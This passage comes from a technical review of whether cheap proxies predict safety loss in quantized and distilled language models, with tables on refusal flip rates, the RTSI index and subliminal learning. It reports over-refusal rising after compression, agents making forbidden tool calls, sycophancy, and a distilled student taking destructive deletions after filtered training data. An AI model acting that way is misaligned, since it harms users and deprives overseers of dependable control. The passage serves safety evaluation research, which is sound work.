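In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared step flipped 68.8% of refusals and separate steps flipped 31.2%, which gives a score of about 55%. A high score means refusal depends mostly on small channels, so finer steps should restore it. The recommended repair is then to give each group of 64 channels its own step. For a lower score, it is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The recommendation also depends on how many layers are sensitive, because damage spread over many layers is harder to repair.

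The table gives the results on AdvBench for the nine main models, each at a bit width chosen to test its repair:

| Model and cache precision | Score | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 100% | Finer steps | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 88.9% | Finer steps | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 87.5% | Finer steps | 51.6% | 7.6% |
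| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 76.9% | Finer steps | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 bits | 75.0% | Finer steps | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 70.0% | Finer steps | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 54.5% | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 50.0% | Finer steps | 19.9% | 5.4% |

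The authors count this as nine correct predictions out of nine. But both repairs store part of the cache more accurately, so some improvement was likely whatever the score. The score alone also doesn't determine the repair, since Yi and Qwen have similar scores but received different repairs.

Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing both repairs on each of four models. The recommended repair worked better each time. For Qwen, the flip rate was 1.9% with the first two layers protected and 88.2% with finer steps. For Gemma, it was 2.7% with finer steps and 79.2% with those layers protected. The other two comparisons were much closer, and the one on Llama involved only a handful of flips.

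The paper then applies the procedure to OLMo-2-7B, from a family it had not used before. The 20-prompt version produced no flips, so it gave no score, but using all 63 of the paper's own prompts gave a score of 100%. Finer steps then cut the flip rate on 200 new prompts from 58.0% to zero and worked better on the original prompts than protecting the most sensitive layer.

Results from rotation, which mixes the channels before rounding so that no single one is an outlier, provide further support. With a 2-bit cache, rotation's effects on four models followed the order of their scores exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Gemma's flip rate fell by 91.7 points, Mistral-7B's by 32.9 and Llama's by 16.0, while Qwen's rose by 12.2.

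The score is a poor predictor of how much a repair will help. KIVI, an existing cache format, gives each key channel its own step within a block of tokens. Across eight models with 2-bit caches, the rank correlation between the score and the share of lost refusals that KIVI recovered is only 0.14, calculated from the authors' tables. KIVI recovered 22% of lost refusals in DeepSeek, which scored 87.5%, and 70% in Llama, which scored 70%. None of the 11 models in the study scored below 50%, so the authors' advice against finer steps for scores below 30% is untested.

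### What the score can stand in for

Per-channel reduction has some trial-level support as a predictor of which repair will work better, which is a different question from whether refusals have survived. Gemma's score is 100%, but it loses 0.8% of refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, so a developer could not use the score to approve or reject either cache. Like the cosine, the score is not defined for a single prompt, so unit-level surrogacy does not apply.

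The experiments also cover only cache quantization, and the score may not carry over to a retrained version of the same model. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou conclude in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that post-training, not architecture, determines how concentrated refusal is. A developer who fine-tunes a model would therefore have to measure the score again.

The theory behind the score concerns activations, but the score also depends on the model's replies. Computing it requires generating replies to harmful requests under two kinds of rounding, then using a classifier to count the lost refusals. A developer could instead count lost refusals on the finished checkpoint.

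## Short refusal tests

Counting how often a compressed model refuses a small sample of harmful requests directly measures one part of safety, the refusal of single requests. The accuracy of this measurement depends on the number and choice of prompts. The count is only a surrogate for truthfulness, over-refusal, resistance to pressure over a long conversation and restraint in using software tools. Compression could change these behaviors without changing the refusal count, just as the drugs in CAST affected survival in ways the heart recordings didn't show. Adding prompts makes the measured refusal rate more precise, but doesn't show whether it predicts the other behaviors.

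### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the compressed model keeps all n refusals in a test. If its true refusal flip rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Refusals tested, none lost | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
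| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a test with 20 prompts finds no lost refusals, the compressed model could still have lost one refusal in eight. Only prompts that the reference model refuses count toward the sample size. If it refuses 60% of the prompts in a 300-prompt test, the sample size is 180, and a test that finds no lost refusals puts an upper bound of 1.7% on the share lost.

Xu and colleagues' 20-prompt test of OLMo-2-7B may have shown no flips because it was so small. Their full set of prompts gave a flip rate of 10.7%, and at that rate 20 refusals would show no flips about one time in ten. The choice of prompts may also have mattered, because the 20 were nearly all plain harmful requests, while the other prompts were privacy questions and jailbreaks.

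The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. The same study measured flip rates on two standard sets of harmful requests:

| Model and cache precision | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, 3 bits | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 4 bits | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4 bits | 4.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 0.8% | 2.6% |

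After compression, Qwen2.5-72B lost about 6 of its 514 refusals on AdvBench, which puts an upper bound of 2.3% on its flip rate there. Its flip rate on HarmBench was six times that bound. The uncompressed model refused 98.8% of AdvBench requests but only 66.9% of HarmBench requests, so it probably refused many of the latter by a narrow margin. A developer who can run 500 prompts would learn more from a varied set than from 500 blatantly harmful requests.

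### Comparing the two models on the same prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Let b be the number of refusals lost and c the number gained among n prompts. Then

loss in refusal rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy declined 54 requests that the original had fulfilled, and fulfilled 13 that the original had declined. Its refusal rate was therefore higher by 41/400, or 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing of responses by prompt would give a standard error of 3.4 points and need three times as many prompts for the same precision. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 if changes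 in both directions were equally likely.

### Ruling out a serious loss

As with the search for a bypass, finding no significant difference does not prove that there is none. If a developer approves copies on that basis, a copy that does differ is more likely to pass when the test collects less data.

A non-significant difference can still be compatible with an unacceptable change, as Kaya's results with forced compliant openings show. By human labels, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful replies 0.7 points more often than the original, which was not significant. But the 90% confidence interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, so the study could not show that the change was within Kaya's chosen tolerance of 5 points. The judge model's labels covered every prompt and gave an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points, which is within that tolerance, but the judge missed too many harmful replies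 for that result to be reliable.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first states a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and approves the copy only if the data rule out a loss that large. With 95% confidence, the requirement is

loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The three tests below all find a loss of 2 points. The margin is 5 points.

| Prompts | Refusals lost, gained | Upper limit on the loss | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
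|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4, 2 | 6.0 points | No | Not established |
| 300 | 12, 6 | 4.3 points | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 120, 60 | 2.7 points | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test finds no significant difference but cannot justify approval, while the largest finds a significant loss of a size the developer has already decided to accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a real case like the largest test. The study ran six leading models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work and may give it tools. One scaffold, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but within the preregistered margin of 2 points.

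If compression causes no true loss, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 6.2 × (share of prompts on which the two models differ) / margin²

When the models differ on 10% of prompts, a test needs about 250 prompts for a 5-point margin, 1,550 for a 2-point margin and 6,200 for a 1-point margin. If a copy has actually lost 2 points, it would need about 680 prompts to pass with a 5-point margin. A short test therefore needs several hundred prompts for a loose margin and several thousand for a strict one. Kadadekar used bands of a few points as practical tolerances and did not run a formal equivalence test for every checkpoint, so his results do not establish that the copies that looked unharmed are equivalent to the originals.

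A copy can also pass a margin on the overall refusal rate after losing many individual refusals. Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache gained almost as many refusals on AdvBench as it lost. It would pass with a 5-point margin, because the upper limit on its net loss is 4.2 points. A developer who cares about particular requests needs a separate margin for the flip rate, perhaps with no tolerance for flips on the most dangerous requests.

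These limits account for chance in which prompts are in the test, but not for errors in scoring the replies. Searching for refusal phrases is the cheapest way to score them, but Gringras found that doing this instead of using a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar proposes looking at how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In one public set of replies, a Llama-2 model refused 79 of 100 requests and opened every refusal with the same five words. If compression makes the wording of a model's refusals more varied, its safety training may be weakening.

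The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when the refusals are spread more evenly over them
- the average length in tokens.

For the Llama-2 model, the first feature is 100% and the second is 1/79. The index measures how far each feature has moved from the reference model, in either direction, and rescales the change so that the smallest among the study's 45 compressed copies is 0 and the largest is 1. It then adds up the four results:

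RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the rescaled change in one feature, and its weight w is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with lost refusals across the 45 copies. The absolute correlation was 0.78 for different openings, 0.66 for length and 0.56 for the most common opening. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points, scored 0.43. Its share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

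With the cut-off at 0.10, the index sent all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger copies for full testing and left 23 of the 45 as low risk. Kadadekar compared it with simpler measures, setting each to leave about the same number of copies as low risk:

| Measure | Dangerous copies caught | Copies left as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| RTSI | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in rate of different openings | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
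| Change in refusal rate | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Change in share of most common opening | 7 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in entropy of openings | 6 of 10 | 23 of 45 |

The refusal-rate baseline oddly missed two of the ten dangerous copies. Kadadekar defines a dangerous copy partly by a fall of at least 10 points in its refusal rate, so a rule that flags every such fall must catch all ten. The baseline could miss two only if it measured refusal differently or if many other copies had changed just as much. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the wording of refusals is more informative than the refusal rate.

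A rule that requires no measurement does almost as well as the index. By Kadadekar's counts, all ten dangerous copies were AWQ, GPTQ, or 2- or 3-bit GGUF copies. Fully testing every copy in those formats would catch all ten and leave 22 of the 45 copies as low risk, one fewer than with the index. That rule also benefits from hindsight, but it shows how little a perfect score on these 45 copies proves. The ten dangerous copies also come from only five models, so the study's 95% lower bound of 72% on the index's detection rate, which treats them as independent, is too optimistic.

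### Criterion contamination

A deeper problem is that the index and the danger it predicts come from the same material. Measurement theory calls this criterion contamination, meaning that the standard for judging a measurement is not independent of the measurement. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) relates it to incorporation bias in medicine, where a diagnostic test contributes to the diagnosis used to assess it. In depression research that Xiao cites, predictions based on the interview that had also determined the patients' scores did better than predictions from a different interview, but this advantage did not carry over to the patients' own reports.

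The index is contaminated through its features, which describe the wording of refusals, while the definition of danger depends on the number of refusals. If a program misclassifies an unusual refusal as an answer, the error can affect both the features and the count. The weights come from correlations with lost refusals in the same 45 copies, which Kadadekar also used to choose the cut-offs.

Kadadekar tested the index by leaving out one copy at a time and recalculating the weights and scaling from the other 44. The index still caught all ten dangerous copies. But the features and cut-offs stayed the same, and the other 44 still included copies of the same model as the one left out. He acknowledges that the features may be overfitted and says the index needs recalibration before it is used elsewhere.

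New models would solve the overfitting but not the contamination. To avoid contamination, researchers would need to measure the outcome separately, for instance with different prompts and human labels for the complete replies. Xiao proves that the separate measurement is necessary. A detector can rank cases perfectly by a label based on surface text and still rank them in any order, even exactly backwards, by the behaviour that matters. Researchers can detect this mismatch only if they have both labels for the same cases.

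Kadadekar looked for outside data but found no public set of refusals from compressed copies of one model, so he tried the index on replies from two different models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. Vicuna had refused nothing, which left no refusal wording to examine, and the formula returned 0, a score in the low-risk band. Kadadekar treated the case as insufficient data, but a developer who automated the check without that safeguard could approve a copy that had stopped refusing.

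Like per-channel reduction, the index saves little work, because it requires the compressed model's replies to harmful requests. Changes in the wording of those replies might reveal damage before the refusal rate falls, but nobody has tested this on copies defined without the index.

### Replies that vary from run to run

Most refusal tests set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model always chooses the most probable next token. Deployed chat models usually run at a higher temperature, so they sometimes choose less probable tokens. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's refusal decisions flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1.

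A developer who samples one reply per prompt learns little about what happens when a user tries again. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, it will probably refuse in a single test, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. At higher temperatures, many replies would flip between refusing and answering even without compression, so the developer also has to compare the reference model with itself.

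In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested whether quantization and temperature worsen each other's effects on safety. They ran nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 replies. AWQ quantization to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. At temperature 1, decisions flipped at a rate of up to 53.0%, even when average attack success changed only modestly. The combined damage from quantization and temperature was mostly no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

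These results suggest that a comparison at temperature 0 can give a fair idea of how compression changes average attack success, but not of how often repeated attempts succeed. AWQ also appears less harmful here than in Kadadekar's study, where three of five AWQ copies were hidden-danger checkpoints. This somewhat strengthens the suspicion that software differences caused some of those failures.

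### When other behaviour moves separately

Kaya ran four kinds of test on the same 4-bit copies. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points:

| Model | Harmful replies after a forced compliant opening | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Plain harmless requests refused | Harmless requests in jailbreak style refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
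| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were significant in the main tests, and some of the other changes may be due to chance. Even so, a developer would have missed the damage to Qwen2.5-3B by running only the jailbreak test, and the change in Llama-3.2-3B by running only the forced-opening test. The compressed Llama refused more jailbreak requests, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change is not clearly an improvement.

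Compression can make over-refusal much worse. Xu and colleagues found that a 3-bit cache slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench but raised its refusal rate on safe prompts from 7.6% to 30.4%. The model had mainly become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The evidence on longer conversations is thin. Xu and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which a user first builds trust, for example by posing as a chemistry teacher with questions about lab safety, and then asks for something harmful. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost six of its eight refusals and Mistral-7B lost none of its six. Xu and colleagues say that conversation amplifies the collapse in models like Qwen, but Qwen lost a smaller share of its refusals in these scenarios (75%) than on single requests (90.3%). Mistral's result doesn't establish that it is robust, because zero losses in six is compatible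 with a true rate of loss of up to 39%. Qwen's failure was at least predictable from the single-request test.

Two compressed copies of the same model can differ in truthfulness even when they are the same size. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to judge statements true or false. Most 4-bit copies scored within a few points of the originals, but the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements joined by "and", while the GPTQ copy scored 93.4%. Two 2-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B differed even more, scoring 92.0% and 49.4% on negated statements. The study did not measure refusal, so it cannot show whether a refusal test would have flagged the bad copies. There is little reason to expect that one would, since judging whether a statement is true involves no decision about whether to help.

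### From refusing to acting

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, can do harm without writing anything a refusal test would catch. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that they attempted forbidden tool calls even when they refused the same kind of request in text. In 219 cases, this happened despite system prompts that reinforced safety. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that access to tools led models to break rules they had followed in text-only settings.

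Part of the explanation may be that refusal tests state the harm openly. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents tasks whose danger was visible only on the screen. When the user's instruction also described the hazard, general-purpose models took the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. Without that description, their rates were 16 to 81 percentage points higher. The models could refuse a harm when it was described, but often failed to infer it from the screen. Compression could damage the ability to infer harm without affecting refusals of explicit requests.

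A model's text outputs can sometimes predict its actions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B in scenarios where pursuing its goal would cause harm. A preference calculated from the model's next-token probabilities almost perfectly predicted the action it then chose, as long as the set-up was otherwise the same. The model made harmful choices more often when it had to act through a tool call.

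These gaps are all between settings, but a surrogate for compression has to predict the change between an original model and its compressed version. If forbidden tool calls always rose in step with lost refusals, a text test would work as a trial-level surrogate even though models behave worse overall as agents. Checking this would require running both the text test and the agent test on many compressed models and their originals.

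### Do refusal benchmarks predict harm?

Even a perfect measurement of refusals on a benchmark doesn't show how much harm people will suffer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% cover only risks their designers already knew about. They also found that 79% rely mainly on a pass or fail rate, which ignores how severe each failure is.

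They also point out that benchmarks ignore how often people make each kind of request, and propose a correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and hate or toxicity 0.14%. The formula gives about one unrefused query in 91,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. If compression lowered both refusal rates by 2 percentage points, it would add nearly three times as many unrefused queries about hate or toxicity as about self-harm. Answering the self-harm queries might still do more damage, so the developer would have to weigh severity as well.

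*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a broader criticism. Many benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. An agent in that situation would receive long, messy inputs, choose among many possible actions and see the results of each one, so its answer to a short description may not predict its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Their argument is weaker against refusal tests for chatbots, because the test request is one a user might send and the reply is the behaviour being tested. It applies fully when the compressed model will run as an agent.

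The best evidence on the other side comes from Gringras, who scored 60,112 replies on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three scaffolds changed the pooled score by less than the 2-point margin, so results from direct prompting carried over well on average. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because it dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions when splitting up the task. Question format alone changed some scores by 5 to 20 points, so some cases where safety seems not to carry over may be measurement errors.

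However, the averages hid large differences between models. Under the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. The study also did not test whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its results support using text tests to describe a group of models, but a developer has to decide about a single checkpoint. If that checkpoint will run inside a scaffold, the developer should compare it with the reference model in the same scaffold.

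## Proxies for distilled models

Quantization rounds the weights of a model that has already had its safety training, whereas a distilled student has its own weights and often its own earlier safety training. The student learns only what the training data bring out of the teacher. If every training prompt is harmless, the data don't show when the teacher would refuse.

In response-based distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's replies. In logit-based distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires access to them. Either kind of training can overwrite what the student learned earlier.

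### Which proxies remain defined

A developer first has to choose a reference model. Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the student refused 85% before distillation and 88% after it. The effect of distillation is the 3-point gain, with the student before distillation as the control. The refusal rate still falls by 7 points if a company replaces the teacher with the student, because the student started 10 points below the teacher.

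| Proxy | Compared with the teacher | Compared with the student before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, text quality | Defined, but a smaller model usually scores lower anyway | Defined |
| Perplexity, KL divergence, total variation | Comparable only if both models divide text into the same tokens | Defined |
| Cosine between refusal directions | Usually undefined, because the activations have different lengths | Defined |
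| Bits per weight, per-channel reduction | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Refusal tests and flip rates | Defined | Defined |

KL divergence has a further weakness here because logit-based distillation often minimizes it directly. A low value on text like the training data shows that the training worked, but not that the student refuses the requests the teacher refuses.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

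In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models with 7 to 9 billion weights into smaller student models from the same families. The students had already learned to refuse harmful requests. During distillation, they learned equally from reference answers and the teacher's probabilities on a standard set of harmless instructions. The researchers trained each student once with the usual chat markers around the text and once with plain text, then tested every version with the markers.

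The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and the average ROUGE-L score on ordinary instructions. Each cell lists the scores for the original student, the student trained on plain text and the student trained with chat markers, in that order.

| Student | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2%, 29.8%, 39.8% | 26.7%, 27.4%, 30.9% | 19.8, 24.8, 29.0 |
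| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6%, 14.3%, 19.6% | 16.0%, 19.2%, 51.4% | 22.4, 23.6, 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7%, 17.8%, 30.8% | 36.3%, 34.9%, 41.0% | 22.5, 24.0, 29.0 |

In every family, the student with the higher ROUGE-L score was the less safe of the two. In Kadadekar's quantized copies, the direction of the relationship between quality and safety varied from model to model.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models associate the chat markers with refusing, and that training on only helpful replies after those markers weakens the association. They consider the student's format the main cause. Their results fit a different explanation at least as well. The damage seems to depend on the teacher and student using matching formats, perhaps because a mismatch makes the teacher's probabilities harder to learn from. When only one of the two Llama models used chat markers, attack success on HarmBench stayed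 between 11.4% and 13.4%, well below the 29.8% when neither did.

The test format also matters. With chat markers, the Qwen student trained on plain text looked slightly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench. Without the markers, the student's attack success rate was 57.7%, compared with 44.9% for the original, so a refusal test in the usual chat format would have missed this loss of safety.

The refusal direction is more informative about these students than about Kadadekar's quantized copies, in which it barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original student's direction was 0.53 to 0.75 after training with chat markers and 0.97 to 0.99 after training on plain text, so in each family the lower cosine went with the greater loss of safety. But the Llama student trained on plain text had a cosine of 0.97, even though attack success on HarmBench rose by 17.6 points. The gap between that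 student's average projections for harmful and harmless prompts also barely changed, from 20.4 in the original to 20.9, so a developer would not have detected the loss of safety from either measurement.

### The teacher's safety score

A developer might expect a safe teacher to produce a safe student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use a safe teacher to improve refusals in many languages. They collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts and trained three students to reproduce them. They tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. On the same set, o1-mini gave unsafe replies 3.1% of the time.

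| Student | Unsafe replies before | After distillation | After distillation on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise could easily be chance, but the other two rises recurred when the researchers repeated the training. About a third of o1-mini's replies were what they call boundary cases, meaning nuanced answers on sensitive subjects instead of flat refusals. Training only on the flat refusals left two students safer than they started. That training set was also smaller, which may explain part of the improvement.

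Students distilled from the same teacher, which scored 3.1%, therefore gave unsafe replies to between 4.0% and 21.6% of prompts. A developer could not have used the teacher's score to decide which students to reject.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unsafe teacher produces an unsafe student. They varied the teacher's safety by subtracting increasing multiples of the refusal direction from its activations. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

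| Amount subtracted | Llama-2-7B: teacher, student | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher, student |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1%, 2% | 4%, 6% |
| 0.10 | 14%, 1% | 23%, 12% |
| 0.15 | 45%, 5% | 59%, 25% |
| 0.20 | 94%, 25% | 83%, 41% |
| 0.25 | 97%, 33% | 92%, 60% |

König and colleagues summarise each result as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

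This ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for the least safe Qwen teacher and 0.32 for the least safe Llama teacher.

These results are the closest thing to trial-level data on distillation. They suggest the teacher's score has some value as a proxy, since the least safe teachers produced the least safe students. But the Llama students hardly changed until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen students got worse much earlier, and we can't predict from two families how a third would behave. The study also did not subtract random directions for comparison, so disturbing the teacher in any way might have done some of the damage.

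The control students barely changed, although they also trained on harmless data. König's controls trained on the model's own answers, while Budathoki's students trained on a different model's answers and on reference answers. Training a model on its own writing probably changes it less.

### Clean training data

König's students became unsafe without seeing a single harmful prompt. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the basic experiment:

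1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student made from the same original model, without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

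A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait, which rules out the possibility that any training on numbers would have the same effect.

A toy model with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose one output, 2w, affects its choice of numbers, and another, 3w, is its preference for cats. At first w is 1, so the outputs are 2 and 3. Strengthening the teacher's preference for cats raises w to 1.1, which also moves its number output to 2.2. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns to output 2.2 must also raise w to 1.1, so its preference for cats rises to 3.3. If the student's two outputs depended on separate weights, it could match the numbers without changing its preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for teachers and students that start from the same weights.

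Such data contains little that a filter could detect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the trait depends on a few tokens, at rare positions where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training mostly prevents the transfer, but nobody could recognise them by reading the data because they are ordinary numbers.

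The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest frozen. With a medium-sized addition, a Qwen student of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal, up from 8.9%. Removing the system prompt used in training cut this to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

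*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find subliminal learning when all the weights were trained, and also between models with different starting points. In tests on small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's exact starting model preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did. The typical gain among these students was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A shared starting point therefore greatly strengthens the effect but is not essential. These were mostly small models without chat training, and the traits were harmless preferences.

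The same study gives another reason to distrust the teacher's score. Teachers with similar preferences passed them on to their students to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference. First-person documents strengthened the teacher's preference, but the student learned less of it. If unsafe behaviour works the same way, two teachers with equal safety scores could produce students that differ considerably in safety.

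In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 tasks that did not call for deletion. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a listed word such as "erase" or "wipe", and trained a student, made from the same Llama model, on the remaining plans. When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

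Part of that rise did not come from the trait. The teacher wrote short plans with a single action, and a student that learns to act at once has fewer chances to investigate. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a version where the model could investigate before acting, the biased student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control student.

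When a language model audited the 1,200 filtered plans, it removed only one, and students trained on the rest were no safer. Datasets look equally clean after filtering, so cleanliness cannot distinguish safe students from unsafe ones. The share of data that the filter rejects may be more useful, since it was between 39% and 84% for the biased teacher but below 1% for the controls. However, with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data and destructive choices still rose by 29 and 16 points respectively.

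### A match on ordinary tasks

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that most work on distillation relies on a "retention assumption" that a student which matches the teacher's main score has kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Matching the score does not guarantee this, because a training objective constrains only the behaviour it measures, on the kind of inputs it uses. Wang's evidence includes a study of distilled code models in which accuracy did not reveal differences in up to 62% of behaviour.

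Dang's deletion-prone student is a clear counterexample. It scored 65.7% on MMLU and 73.2% on a set of school maths problems, while the original model, from which both the teacher and the student came, scored 68.4% and 70.4%. A developer comparing these scores would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Checking only whether a model's answer is correct can also miss harm in its explanation. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a question calls for treating demographic groups differently, and to explain why. Distillation raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In one example, the student correctly judged that a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics for a religious post, then added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The teacher had been instructed to avoid elaborating on harmful content.

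Distillation can also improve some safety outcomes while worsening others. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers had made the reasoning models by fine-tuning on worked solutions, by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The distilled models compared with their chat baselines as follows:

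| Measure | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
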